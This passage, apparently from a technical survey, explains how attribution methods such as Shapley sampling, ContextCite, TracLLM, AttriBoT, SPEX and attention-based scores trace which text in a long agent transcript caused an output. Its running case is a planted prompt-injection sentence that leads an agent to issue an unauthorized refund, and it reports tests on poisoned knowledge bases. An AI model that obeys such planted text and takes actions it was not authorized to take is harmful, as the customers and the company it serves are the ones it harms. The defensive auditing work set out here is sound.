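corrected φᵢ = estimated φᵢ − c × (estimated ψᵢ − exact ψᵢ)

Subsets that happen to make the estimate of ψᵢ too high probably make the estimate of φᵢ too high as well. With the best choice of c, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but one of 0.5 removes only 25%.

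Goldwasser and Hooker build the simple model from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its slope and curvature at one point. In tests on five datasets, most with about 20 features, the correction reduced the variance by up to 90% and made the rankings more consistent. It may help less with a long transcript, because slopes measured at the full transcript may not accurately predict how a language model responds when large parts of the text are missing.

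#### Choosing subsets with a guarantee

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which changes how KernelSHAP draws its subsets. Leverage measures how strongly a single observation can influence a regression. In KernelSHAP's regression, where each observation is a subset, all subsets of the same size have the same leverage, and the total leverage is the same for every size. Leverage SHAP therefore makes every size from 1 to n − 1 equally likely. It draws subsets in complementary pairs without repetition and reweights the results to account for the new probabilities.

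Its guarantee is that, with probability 1 − d, the total squared error is at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. The number of runs required is on the order of

n log(n / d) + n / (εd)

The auditor chooses ε, while γ depends on the model and the text. γ measures how large the part of v that a sum of separate scores fails to fit is relative to the part it fits. If the units' effects simply add up, γ and the error are both zero. Strong interactions between units increase γ, and in Musco and Witter's experiments every regression method became less accurate as γ rose.

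For a fixed ε, the number of runs grows only slightly faster than n, while the permutation bound for total squared error grows slightly faster than n². The formula leaves out a constant factor, so an auditor can't use it to calculate how many runs are needed. With 200 units, ε = 0.02 and d = 0.05, the second term alone is 200,000 before multiplying by that constant. The guarantee also applies to the total error, so the relative error in a small score could still be large. Musco and Witter point out that estimating Shapley values to within a given relative error is NP-hard, which means no efficient method for the general case is known or likely to exist.

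In practice the method does much better than the formula suggests. The tests used ten runs per feature on decision-tree models, whose exact Shapley values can be computed. On the hardest of eight datasets, the method's total squared error averaged 1.4% of the sum of squared scores, compared with 2.3% for an optimized KernelSHAP and 11.8% for the basic version. Across all eight datasets, it halved the optimized version's error on average. Ten runs per unit would mean 2,000 runs for the refund transcript, but it could need more if language models have stronger interactions than these trees.

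### How 32 ablations can score 98 sentences

In one test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 ablations to explain a model's answer about the weather in Antarctica. The context contained 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't find a unique set of weights here, because it would have only 32 equations for 99 unknowns, one for each sentence and one for the starting level. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit the results perfectly.

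LASSO chooses among them by favoring small total weight, which works well when only a few sentences matter. In this example, two sentences mattered and their effects roughly added up, so the 32 results formed four clusters, depending on whether both sentences, only the first, only the second or neither was present. An irrelevant sentence could be mistaken for an important one only if it happened to be present in nearly the same ablations. This is unlikely even with many irrelevant sentences, because there are 2³², or about 4 billion, ways for a sentence to be present or absent across 32 ablations.

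Under these conditions, the number of ablations can grow with the logarithm of the number of units. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) proposes a logarithmic budget and contrasts it with a common rule of about ten samples per feature, which would require about 980 ablations for the 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also checked how often a response depended on only a few sentences. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by at least a factor of two. In both news summaries and question answering, usually only a few sentences were relevant, even when the context contained many. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out and other simple methods on three datasets, and it improved further with up to 256. In tests with prompt injections, it ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. An injection that determines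 the answer by itself is ideal for the method because a single unit explains nearly all of the change.

### When sparse regression fails

#### Many weak causes

Suppose 50 of the 200 units each change the fitted value by 0.3, some up and some down. In a random ablation, the other 49 together add noise with a standard deviation of about 1. If we estimate a unit's effect by comparing the 16 runs that contain it with the 16 that don't, the standard error is 0.37, which is larger than the effect itself. LASSO will set many of the 50 weights to zero and may assign weight to irrelevant units. If the effects added up exactly, 201 suitable runs would determine all the weights, but that is as many runs as exact leave-one-out scores take.

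#### Repeated and joint causes

If five units are all necessary for the refund, a random ablation keeps all five with probability 1/32. An auditor who runs 32 ablations should expect to see the effect about once, and has a 36% chance of never seeing it. The odds are the same when any one of five copies is enough, because only one ablation in 32 removes them all.

More ablations don't fully solve this, because the score being estimated is also small. With m repeated or joint causes, the Banzhaf value that ContextCite estimates for each cause is 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ of the total change, while the Shapley value that permutation sampling estimates is 1/m. For five causes, that is 1/16 instead of 1/5. For twenty, it is about 1/524,000 instead of 1/20. Repeated causes are therefore much harder to detect with ContextCite than with permutation sampling.

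#### Losing half of the transcript

A random ablation of the refund transcript removes about 100 of its 200 units. The company's standing instructions and the customer's request are each removed half the time. Without them, the model may have no reason to call a refund tool, with or without the planted sentence. Most of the variation in the fitted values then comes from text slightly raising the probability of an extremely unlikely call. Permutation sampling also includes such incomplete transcripts, but every order ends with the full transcript, so it always includes the step at which the refund becomes likely.

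One remedy is to keep the units that define the task in every ablation and score only the rest. Another is to remove fewer units. If each unit stays with a probability of 90%, five necessary units all remain in 59% of the runs instead of 3%. However, each unit is absent from only a tenth of the runs, so with the same noise, an equally precise estimate takes 2.8 times as many runs. The score being estimated also becomes more like a leave-one-out score. Repeated causes become harder to find, because two copies of the planted sentence are both absent in only 1% of the ablations.

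*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested word-level scores on long contracts and scientific papers, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The scores came from LIME, and Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as one version of this general method. With 1,000 random samples per document, removing the highest-scoring words had no measurable effect on the model's answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues call this attribution dilution and say it comes from having too few samples for so many words. When they kept most of the document fixed and varied only the words in a preselected region, removing the 100 highest-scoring words from the contracts lowered the probability of GPT-4o's answer by about 0.75.

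Restricting the variation to one region reduced the number of unknowns and also kept the rest of the document intact. Either change could have helped, so this result doesn't show that more samples alone would have been enough. LIME also failed with 10,000 samples on a smaller substitute model, although that model may have relied on different words. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by choosing each subset based on earlier results, while *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates all leave-one-out scores from fewer runs.

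An auditor can test a fitted model by using it to predict the results of new random ablations, then comparing those predictions with the language model's actual behavior. Poor predictions show that the model fits badly. However, a model that predicts well can still miss a repeated cause, because few random ablations remove every copy. The auditor should therefore also remove the highest-scoring units together from the otherwise complete transcript. If the refund remains likely, the remaining text contains at least one sufficient cause that the scores missed.

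## Reducing the cost of attribution on long inputs

Estimating Shapley values for the refund transcript can take thousands of model runs, each on up to 60,000 tokens. Researchers reduce this work by reusing earlier computation, scoring units in groups, substituting a smaller model, or assuming that the output responds to missing text in some simple way. Reusing computation leaves the scores essentially unchanged, but the other methods each rely on an assumption about the model or the transcript.

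### Reusing earlier computation

At each attention layer, an autoregressive model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. These vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the auditor removes unit 150, the vectors for units 1 to 149 stay the same, so the program can store them and recompute only the rest. This technique, key-value caching, saves about half the computation for a full set of leave-one-out scores. Liu and colleagues use it in AttriBoT and measured a speed-up of 1.6 times, with only small rounding differences in the scores.

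The saving is larger for units near the end of the input. Removing unit 190 means recomputing only the last ten units, while removing unit 37 means recomputing 163. The method also requires a model that processes text in one direction. In a masked-diffusion model, the vectors for earlier tokens also depend on later tokens, so removing any unit changes the vectors for all the remaining tokens.

Scoring units in the order they occurred, as Qian and colleagues do, benefits much more because every partial transcript is the beginning of the full one. One pass over the full transcript stores all the vectors, and computing each score then takes only a short run over the tokens of the refund call.

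### Searching through groups of units

TracLLM, a method by Wang and colleagues, searches for the K texts that contribute most to an output. The following example uses 200 texts and the default of K = 5.

1. Keep halving the context until there are more than five groups. This gives eight groups of 25 texts.
2. Score each group as if it were a single unit, for example with Shapley estimates from 20 random orders.
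3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and drop the other three from the context.
4. Split each remaining group in half and score the new groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until five single texts remain.

| Round | Groups scored | Texts per group | Texts still in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 12–13 | 125 |
| 3 | 10 | 6–7 | 60–65 |
| 4 | 10 | 3–4 | 30–35 |
| 5 | 10 | 1–2 | 15–20 |
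| 6 | up to 10 | 1 | 5–10 |

With 20 orders per round, the search takes at most about 1,160 model runs, compared with 4,000 for ordinary permutation sampling with 20 orders. The context also shrinks from round to round, so the search processes about a ninth as many tokens. For a fixed K, the number of tokens processed grows in proportion to the number of texts, rather than to its square as in ordinary permutation sampling.

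The search assumes that a group containing a cause will rank among the top K in every round. Wang and colleagues prove this when either all the causes are necessary or any one of them is enough. The proof requires exact Shapley values, a value function that is always 1 or 0, and a K at least as large as the number of causes. Any group containing a cause then scores above zero, while the rest score exactly zero. With log-probabilities and random sampling, irrelevant groups rarely score exactly zero, so they can outrank a group containing a weak cause.

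#### Losing a joint cause

Suppose the refund requires both the planted sentence in unit 37 and the memory of well-rated refunds in unit 160. In the first round, the planted sentence is in the second group and the memory is in the seventh. Exact Shapley values give these two groups 1/2 each, so both survive. The single-unit score gives them zero because neither can produce the refund alone, and both are dropped if five other groups have even slight positive effects.

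Sampling error can have the same result. The memory's group gets credit only in orders where it comes after the planted sentence's group. With five random orders, each group has a 1 in 32 chance of never getting credit, so one of the two scores zero in 1 search out of 16. With 20 orders, this happens about once in 500,000 searches.

If the search drops one joint cause, it loses the other too. Without the memory, the planted sentence can't produce the refund in any later round, so it scores zero whichever scoring method the search uses. The search still returns five texts, and their ranking doesn't show that the real causes are missing. An auditor can check with one extra run containing only those five texts and the units that define the task. If the refund is unlikely in that run, the search has dropped something necessary.

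Pruning also removes text that works against the refund. If a policy paragraph makes the refund less likely, its group gets a low score and may be removed early. Later rounds then explain a refund the agent made without the policy in its input. Keeping the company's instructions and the customer's request in every run avoids this.

#### Averaging the largest contributions and combining methods

TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of contributions, or the largest four when there are 20 orders. In one test with five malicious documents, this raised the Shapley search's precision, the share of selected texts that are malicious, from 78% to 90%.

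Averaging only the largest contributions also inflates the scores of irrelevant groups. If an irrelevant group's contributions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the four largest of 20 average about 0.13. The group would then rank above a weak but steady cause that adds 0.1 in every order. Sampling more orders doesn't remove this bias, which is largest for groups whose effects vary most between orders.

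TracLLM runs the whole search three times, with the single-unit score, the leave-one-out score and the Shapley estimate. It doubles the leave-one-out scores to make them more comparable with the others, then gives each text the highest of its three scores, counting zero for any search that pruned it. Taking the highest score assumes that high scores are more trustworthy than low ones. It helps with the planted sentence and the memory. Removing the group that contains either one prevents the refund, so the leave-one-out search keeps both. But taking the highest score also keeps a false alarm from any one search.

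#### Accuracy and time

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the first test below, an attacker had planted five false texts per question in a knowledge base, and the model answered from 50 retrieved texts. The other tests used the setup described earlier, with five copies of a malicious instruction in a long document. Recall is the share of malicious texts the method found.

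| Test | Average context | Precision | Recall | TracLLM | Shapley, 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50 texts | 89% | 89% | 144 s | 304 s |
| QMSum (meetings) | 10,614 words | 98% | 77% | 359 s | 1,703 s |
| MuSiQue (Wikipedia) | 11,214 words | 94% | 77% | 404 s | 1,876 s |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 18,409 words | 96% | 84% | 645 s | 4,280 s |

The search added little on Natural Questions, where it found 89% of the false texts and the single-unit score found 87% in 1.8 seconds. Most of these texts could mislead the model by themselves, and the single-unit score works best in that case. The search was more useful when the attacker planted only one false text per question. In that setting, it found an average of 92% of the false texts across three datasets, compared with 78% for the single-unit score.

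When more than K texts (here, five) caused the output, the auditor can remove the five found, check whether the output changes, and search again if it doesn't. With ten copies of a malicious instruction in a document, this took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the malicious passages.

Accuracy did not decline between 10,600 and 18,400 words, but these datasets differ in more than length. Wang and colleagues also timed TracLLM on artificial contexts of 10,000 to 40,000 words. At 40,000 words, Shapley estimates with 20 orders took 18 times as long as TracLLM. The time saved grew with length, but they timed only one example at each length. They did not report accuracy, so the test does not show whether the search still finds the causes.

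### Smaller contexts and smaller models

AttriBoT also starts with groups when approximating leave-one-out scores. It removes each paragraph in turn, joins the few with the largest effects into a shortened context, and then removes each sentence from that context in turn. For 200 sentences in 20 paragraphs of ten, keeping three paragraphs takes 50 runs instead of 200. Because the last 30 runs also use the shortened context, total computation falls by a factor of about 8.5.

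This procedure assumes that a group's effect is close to the sum of its parts' effects, and that sentences have the same effects in the shortened context as in the full one. Suppose the transcript contains two copies of the planted sentence in different groups, and the first pass keeps only one of those groups because it also contains the order number. The remaining copy has a leave-one-out score of zero in the full transcript, but a high score in the shortened one because the other copy is gone. This error happens to help the auditor, but the score no longer measures the sentence's effect in the transcript that led to the refund. With joint causes, pruning one sentence instead reduces its partner's score to zero, even though the partner was necessary in the full transcript.

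The largest saving comes from using a proxy model, a smaller model that computes the scores for the original model's output. Removing text must affect the two models similarly, but the proxy doesn't have to produce the output itself. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Proxies from other model families often did somewhat worse.

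Assuming that a small model relies on the same sentences as the large one is riskier for an attack than for a factual question. If the large model follows a planted instruction that is too subtle for the small one, removing the instruction barely changes the small model's probabilities, and the real cause gets a score near zero. One compromise is to use the small model to select candidate sentences and the large model to score them. When an 8-billion-parameter model kept ten sentences out of about 41, it retained 85% of the sentences that mattered most to the large model, which never scored the other 15%.

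Combining these techniques made AttriBoT more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out scoring. To measure fidelity, Liu and colleagues used a statistical outlier test on the exact scores to identify the few sources with unusually large effects. They then used mean average precision to measure how near the top of the approximate ranking these sources came. For each important source, they calculated the share of sources ranked at or above it that were important, then averaged these shares. If two important sources rank first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 1/2, which average 0.75.

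On HotpotQA, the 300-fold speed-up caused only a 10% drop in agreement with the sentences that people had marked as important. Agreement with the large model's own scores matters more in an audit, and it dropped by more than 10%.

The contexts averaged between 1,249 and 4,116 tokens. Liu and colleagues left out or shortened the longest ones because computing exact scores for comparison would have taken too long. The fidelity results therefore don't extend to 60,000 tokens. Even a perfect approximation of leave-one-out scores would miss the influence of repeated text, as the exact scores do. Liu and colleagues recommend deleting duplicates before scoring. In an audit, it is safer to keep the transcript as it is and remove all copies of a text together, because the number of copies may have helped the attack work.

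### Looking for a few strong interactions

Spectral methods estimate the effects of combinations of units as well as those of single units. They use the fact that any function of n units, each present or absent, is a sum of 2ⁿ simple terms. Each term belongs to one set of units and is +1 if an even number of them are present and −1 if an odd number are. Its coefficient measures how strongly the output depends on that set. Write χᵢ for the term of unit i, which is −1 if the unit is present and +1 if it is absent. The earlier examples of joint and repeated causes then become

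x₁x₂ = ¼ − ¼χ₁ − ¼χ₂ + ¼χ₁χ₂

x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ = ¾ − ¼χ₁ − ¼χ₂ − ¼χ₁χ₂

The coefficients for the single units are the same in both cases, which is why their Shapley values are also the same. The coefficients for the pair have opposite signs, so an auditor who knew them could tell whether both causes are needed or either one is enough.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume that only a few coefficients are large and that each involves few units, usually no more than five. They choose the ablations so that the coefficients fall into a limited number of bins. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, repeating the ablations with certain units switched changes its sign in a pattern that identifies the units that coefficient involves. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, so the method tolerates some noise in the outputs.

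SPEX needs many runs even when n is small, though the number grows only with the logarithm of n. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 20,000 for 100 units. By the same formula, 200 units would take about 23,000. On inputs of up to about 1,000 units, SPEX predicted the model's output under random ablations up to 20% better than methods that score units separately. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary.

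If many coefficients are large, several fall into the same bin and the method can't separate them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. Even a simple cause can violate the sparsity assumption. If m units are all necessary, the product x₁x₂…xₘ spreads over 2ᵐ coefficients, each of size 1/2ᵐ. Two joint causes give four coefficients of 1/4, but twenty give about a million coefficients of about one millionth, too small to detect in any realistic number of runs. Twenty copies of the planted sentence create the same problem.

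ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX because it also assumes that interactions are hierarchical. If a set of units has a large coefficient, most of the sets made by removing one unit from it should have large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues found that this held for over 80% of these smaller sets in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They fit decision trees to the results of random ablations, since trees are good at building up combinations one unit at a time. They then read the coefficients from the trees and found that about 200 coefficients were enough.

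Ordinary joint causes satisfy this assumption, as the single-unit terms in x₁x₂ show. The assumption fails when one text reverses the effect of another. Suppose the agent issues the refund if exactly one of two texts is present, because each alone reads as an instruction to refund, but together they look like a trick. This function equals ½ − ½χ₁χ₂, which has no single-unit terms, so a tree that splits on one unit at a time cannot detect from a single split that either text matters.

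The tests covered inputs of up to 512 words or 128 sentences. SPEX identified influential text no better than LASSO on three of four datasets when given the same number of runs as ProxySPEX, so an auditor limited to few runs should not choose it over simpler methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that SPEX has been tried on only a few datasets, and that human annotations only list relevant text, so they correspond poorly to interactions.

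### Sketching all leave-one-out scores at once

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* takes a different approach, which needs no sparsity. It gives each token i a weight wᵢ, where 0 keeps the token, 1 removes it, and values in between reduce how much other tokens can draw on it. The log-probability of the output is then a smooth function of the weights, and we can expand it around the full transcript, where all weights are zero:

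v(w) = v(0) + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

Removing only token i sets wᵢ to 1 and leaves the other weights at 0. The change in v is therefore aᵢ + bᵢᵢ + cᵢᵢᵢ + …, where c stands for the third-order coefficients. The leave-one-out score is this change with its sign reversed.

#### The stability condition

Let ‖Tᵣ‖ be the square root of the sum of all squared coefficients of order r. The function is stable if, for every positive number B and every order r,

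‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

The guarantee uses B = 4, so the limit on the coefficients shrinks by a factor of four with each order. The number α(4) sets the overall scale, and it must stay bounded as the transcript grows.

This requirement is demanding because the sum includes every token and every combination of tokens. If each of 600 tokens has a first-order coefficient of 0.01, ‖T₁‖ is about 0.24. With 60,000 such tokens, it is about 2.4, and α(4) must be at least ten times as large. Stability therefore requires that either most tokens have almost no influence or each token's influence shrinks as the context grows.

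#### The backward–forward sketch

One ordinary backward pass gives all the first-order coefficients aᵢ exactly. The method estimates the higher-order ones as follows.

1. Draw a random complex number gⱼ for every token.
2. Calculate how the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction of these numbers. For the second order, this gives Σⱼ bᵢⱼgⱼ for every token i at once.
3. Multiply the result for token i by the complex conjugate of gᵢ. The term with bᵢᵢ becomes bᵢᵢ|gᵢ|², which averages bᵢᵢ. The terms for other tokens average zero, because their random numbers are independent of gᵢ.
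4. Treat the higher orders similarly, repeat with new random numbers, discard the most extreme results and average the rest.
5. Estimate how noisy each token's result is, and compute the scores of the noisiest tokens exactly by removing them.

The name comes from step 2, which applies forward differentiation along one direction to the backward pass that computes the gradient. A token's noise comes from its interactions with other tokens. Stability limits the sum of the squared noise over all tokens, however many there are, so only a limited number can be noisy enough to need exact treatment.

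As a result, the number of evaluations needed to keep every error below ε × α(4) grows as √log(1/ε) / ε and does not depend on the number of tokens. The paper also proves that no method that uses only the model's outputs, gradients and derivatives along chosen directions can do better by more than a constant factor, though a method that uses the network's internal structure might.

Constant factors matter in practice. With the settings used in the proof, ε = 1/16 and a 5% chance of failure require about 14,800 evaluations. For ε = 1/64, the number is about 58,500, barely fewer than the 60,001 runs needed for exact scores on 60,000 tokens, and each sketch takes more computation than an ordinary run. For 200 units, exact removal takes only 201 runs, so the guarantee offers no saving.

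#### A test on 12 chunks

The paper's experiment was very small. The prompt contained 12 short chunks of text, and only the seventh answered the question. The model was the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, run in 64-bit arithmetic. The researchers ran 128 trials with eight sketches each. In every trial, they evaluated the seventh chunk exactly, kept it in the prompt and sketched only the other eleven.

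For those eleven chunks, the estimated size of the coefficients fell with each order up to the fourth. The estimates also varied less than those from an earlier kind of sketch with the same number of repetitions. The paper calls the experiments "extremely minimal" and a proof of concept, and notes that removing all 12 chunks one by one might be faster.

The test provides evidence of stability only for text that hardly affected the answer, and only in one short prompt. In an audit, the influential text may consist of dozens of related units instead of one obvious chunk that the auditor can set aside. The test also doesn't show whether the higher-order estimates would remain reliable in the 16-bit arithmetic that large models usually use.

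### Length, or what comes with it

The sketching result shows that more tokens don't necessarily make scores less reliable for the same number of runs. If α(4) stays the same, a transcript of 60,000 tokens needs no more evaluations than one of 6,000, although each evaluation takes longer. TracLLM has trouble when there are more causes than K or when causes depend on text it has pruned, and spectral methods have trouble when many units interact. Adding a thousand irrelevant log entries causes none of these problems. Long agent transcripts may still be harder to attribute in practice, because agents copy and combine information as they work.

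Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring how α(4) and the interactions change with length. They could start with a short transcript that ends in the refund and extend it in two ways, once with irrelevant tool results and once with further steps that repeat or build on the planted sentence. They can estimate ‖Tᵣ‖ at each length from the existing sketches. If ‖Tᵣ‖ rises only in the second series, the added dependencies are the problem, rather than length itself. If it also rises with irrelevant text, the fixed number of evaluations no longer guarantees a fixed error.

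The same transcripts would also show how accurate the faster methods are, since 200 units are few enough to compute exact leave-one-out scores. Checking a random sample of the pruned units instead is less informative. If 30 sampled units are all irrelevant, up to about 10% of the pruned units could still matter, and in the refund case a single one is enough.

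## Reading the scores: what tests on long prompts have measured

To test an attribution method, researchers need a prompt where they already know which text causes the model's answer. One way to make one is to hide a relevant sentence in a long irrelevant passage and ask the model about it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this design in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. As the prompt grew, the relevant text got a shrinking share of the total credit, but on two of the three models they tested, it also stood out more from the surrounding text. The paper concluded that popular attribution methods break down on long prompts, which is a broader claim than these measurements support.

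### A secret sentence in irrelevant text

Each prompt starts with general instructions for the model, known as the system prompt, followed by a long passage of unrelated text. Somewhere in that passage is a secret sentence, which in one example gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin. The prompt ends by asking for the password. Hagazin is an invented name, so the model can't answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues first checked that the model answered correctly, then used each method to attribute the answer to the tokens of the prompt. They evaluated the scores with the hit ratio:

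hit ratio = (score of system prompt + secret sentence + question) / total score

A method that gave no credit to the filler would have a hit ratio of 1. They averaged the results over three runs and over positions from 10% to 90% of the way through the context, but reported no error bars. They tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, and Mistral 7B and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on up to 10,000. These are the hit ratios for Mistral, in percent:

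| Method | Source of the scores | 1K | 3K | 5K | 10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Same score for every token | 7.20 | 2.40 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| GradNorm | Size of the gradient | 10.22 | 3.23 | 2.41 | 1.17 |
| Input × Gradient | Gradient times embedding | 13.58 | 3.31 | 2.28 | 1.81 |
| TokenSHAP | Sampled Shapley values | 15.54 | 10.27 | 6.37 | 3.73 |
| TDD | Internal states projected onto the vocabulary | 13.28 | 9.23 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
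| AtMan | Effect of perturbing attention to a token | 20.22 | 13.33 | 7.18 | 3.12 |
| AT2 | Learned mix of attention weights | 20.43 | 14.41 | 10.03 | 5.59 |
| ABO | Optimized changes to attention | 45.34 | 27.77 | 18.92 | 15.43 |

Even ABO, which Zhang and colleagues designed, assigned over half the credit to filler at 1,000 tokens and about 85% at 10,000. In a version of the test with several output tokens, which is closer to a tool call, AT2's score fell from 13.39% to 3.19% and ABO's from 40.93% to 13.18%. The misplaced credit went disproportionately to common words such as "the" and "of", and to sentence and paragraph breaks.

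### How AT2 and ABO use attention

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token it processes, a head computes a number called a logit for each token in view, and the softmax function turns these logits into positive weights that sum to 1. The weights show where the head draws information from, which makes them a natural candidate for attributions. Heads do different jobs, however, and averaging the weights over all heads works well for some models and badly for others.

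Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how far to rely on each head. AT2, their method, computes

scoreᵢ = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from the output to unit i in head h)

AT2 fits its coefficients θₕ on 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations of each, or 64,000 model runs in all. It uses the coefficients whose scores best predict how the ablations change the probability of the output. The coefficients then work for new texts without further ablations, and computing the scores takes less than half as long as one forward run. In the paper's tests, AT2 matched ContextCite-style regressions that used many ablations per text.

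ABO, short for Attention Bias Optimization, changes the attention instead of reading it. It adds a bias αⱼ to the logit of each input token j, with the same bias in every head and layer, and then adjusts the biases to minimize

−log p(output | α) + λ Σⱼ σ(αⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid function and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimizing the first term raises the probability of the output, while the penalty discourages large biases on tokens that don't help. The optimization takes up to 50 to 200 steps, depending on the length of the context, and the final biases provide the scores.

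A high ABO score means that more attention to a token would make the output more likely. It doesn't measure how much the token influenced the original run. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this effect of added attention with a prompt that contained three contradictory passwords. The model favored the first, but adding bias to the second raised the probability of its password from about 14% to 40% and changed the answer. They also tested 50 math problems that a model had failed by misreading or overlooking a word. After they chose the critical words by hand and added bias to them, the model solved 45. In both demonstrations, the bias increased the influence of text that had had too little. In the refund case, ABO could therefore give a high score to a policy paragraph that would justify the refund but that the agent barely used. An auditor should delete any high-scoring unit and measure the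 effect before calling it a cause.

### Why the hit ratio falls

Uniform scores ignore the content of the prompt. Their hit ratio also falls by a factor of ten, because the roughly 72 tokens that count as relevant make up 7.2% of 1,000 tokens but only 0.72% of 10,000. AT2 improves relative to this chance level, from 2.8 times the hit ratio of uniform scoring at 1,000 tokens to 7.8 times at 10,000.

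The hit ratio also determines how much an average relevant token scores relative to an average irrelevant one. If h is the hit ratio and u is the relevant share of the tokens, the average relevant score is proportional to h/u and the average irrelevant score to (1 − h)/(1 − u). Dividing one by the other gives

relative score = [h / (1 − h)] / [u / (1 − u)]

For AT2 this is 0.257/0.0776 ≈ 3.3 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0592/0.00725 ≈ 8.2 at 10,000. The same calculation for the other methods on Mistral gives:

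| Method | Relative score at 1K | Relative score at 10K |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Input × Gradient | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 10.7 | 25.2 |

The two gradient methods barely separate relevant from irrelevant tokens at either length, so length is not their main problem. The other methods separate them better in longer prompts, but not by enough to offset the extra filler. AT2 would have needed a relative score of 35 at 10,000 tokens to keep its hit ratio at 20.43%. With 72 relevant tokens in a transcript of 60,000, a relative score of 8.2 gives a hit ratio of about 1%.

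The improvement is not universal. On Llama 2, AT2's hit ratio rose from 2.8 times chance at 1,000 tokens to 4.9 times at 3,000, then fell to 3.5 times at 4,000. Input × Gradient ended slightly below chance. Prompts of 4,000 tokens nearly fill Llama 2's context window, which may explain the drop, but the drop could also be an early sign of real deterioration.

Relative scores are averages over all the relevant text, including the system prompt and the question. In the published example, the secret sentence has only 17 of the roughly 72 relevant tokens, and the question has 19. A method that favored the end of the prompt would therefore beat chance without finding the secret sentence. In an audit, the planted instruction corresponds to the secret sentence, and a test should report the instruction's scores separately.

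#### The same ranking with a different hit ratio

Suppose that all relevant tokens score 8.2 and all irrelevant tokens score 1. Squaring the scores changes them to about 67 and 1, which raises the hit ratio at 10,000 tokens from 5.6% to about 33%. It doesn't change the ranking or the information in the scores.

Other measures have a similar weakness. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its score. These tests compare methods unfairly because they keep more of the text for a method with higher average scores. Huang and Chan correct this by raising the scores to a power that makes the expected number of kept tokens equal across methods.

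ABO's advantage in hit ratio may partly come from this kind of rescaling, because its penalty directly encourages most scores to be small. The level of the scores also depends on when the optimization stops. Softmax responds only to differences between logits, so lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the output.

A method can have a low hit ratio and still predict the effects of ablations almost perfectly. Suppose the output depends on one of 10,000 tokens, and a method gives that token a score of 1 but also adds 0.001 to every token's score. The added scores total 10, so the hit ratio is about 9%. In random ablations that keep each token with probability ½, the number of kept tokens hardly varies, so the added scores contribute almost the same amount each time. The predicted effects therefore have a correlation of 0.995 with the true ones. AT2's training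 maximizes this kind of correlation, so it does little to reduce a small score added to every token.

The background does matter when an auditor adds up token scores, because the background scores in a long log can add up to more than the planted sentence's total, as in the earlier comparison of units of different lengths. Most of the total across the prompt may also be background, so it would be wrong to report that the planted sentence accounts for only a small share of the refund.

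### Whether the right unit still ranks high

An auditor deciding which units to read first needs only the ranking. A unit ranks first if its score exceeds the largest false score, whatever the false scores add up to. Suppose the false scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The chance that one of them exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2), so among n irrelevant units about n × e^(−t²/2) do. This number falls to 1 at

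t = √(2 ln n)

The formula therefore gives a largest false score of about 3.7 standard deviations among 1,000 units and 4.8 among 100,000. These are slight overestimates, since the typical maximum is closer to 3.2 and 4.4, but they show how slowly the maximum grows. A cause that scores 6 standard deviations has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being outscored among 100,000 units. But its share of the total absolute score falls from about 0.7% among 1,000 units to 0.007% among 100,000.

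This assumes that neither the cause's score nor the spread of the false scores changes with length. The result also depends on how common extreme false scores are:

| False scores | Largest of n grows as | Increase from 1,000 to 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | √(2 ln n) | 1.3 times |
| Exponential tail | ln n | 1.7 times |
| Power law, P(score > x) proportional to 1/x³ | n^(1/3) | 4.6 times |

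Under the power law, a cause near the top of a ranking of 1,000 units could easily rank too low to notice among 100,000. In practice, false scores probably have heavier tails than a normal distribution, because they concentrate on particular words and punctuation marks. They are also partly systematic, so repeating the calculation won't average them out. A better check is to score a harmless action from the same transcript. If a paragraph break scores highly for both actions, its score is weak evidence about what caused the refund.

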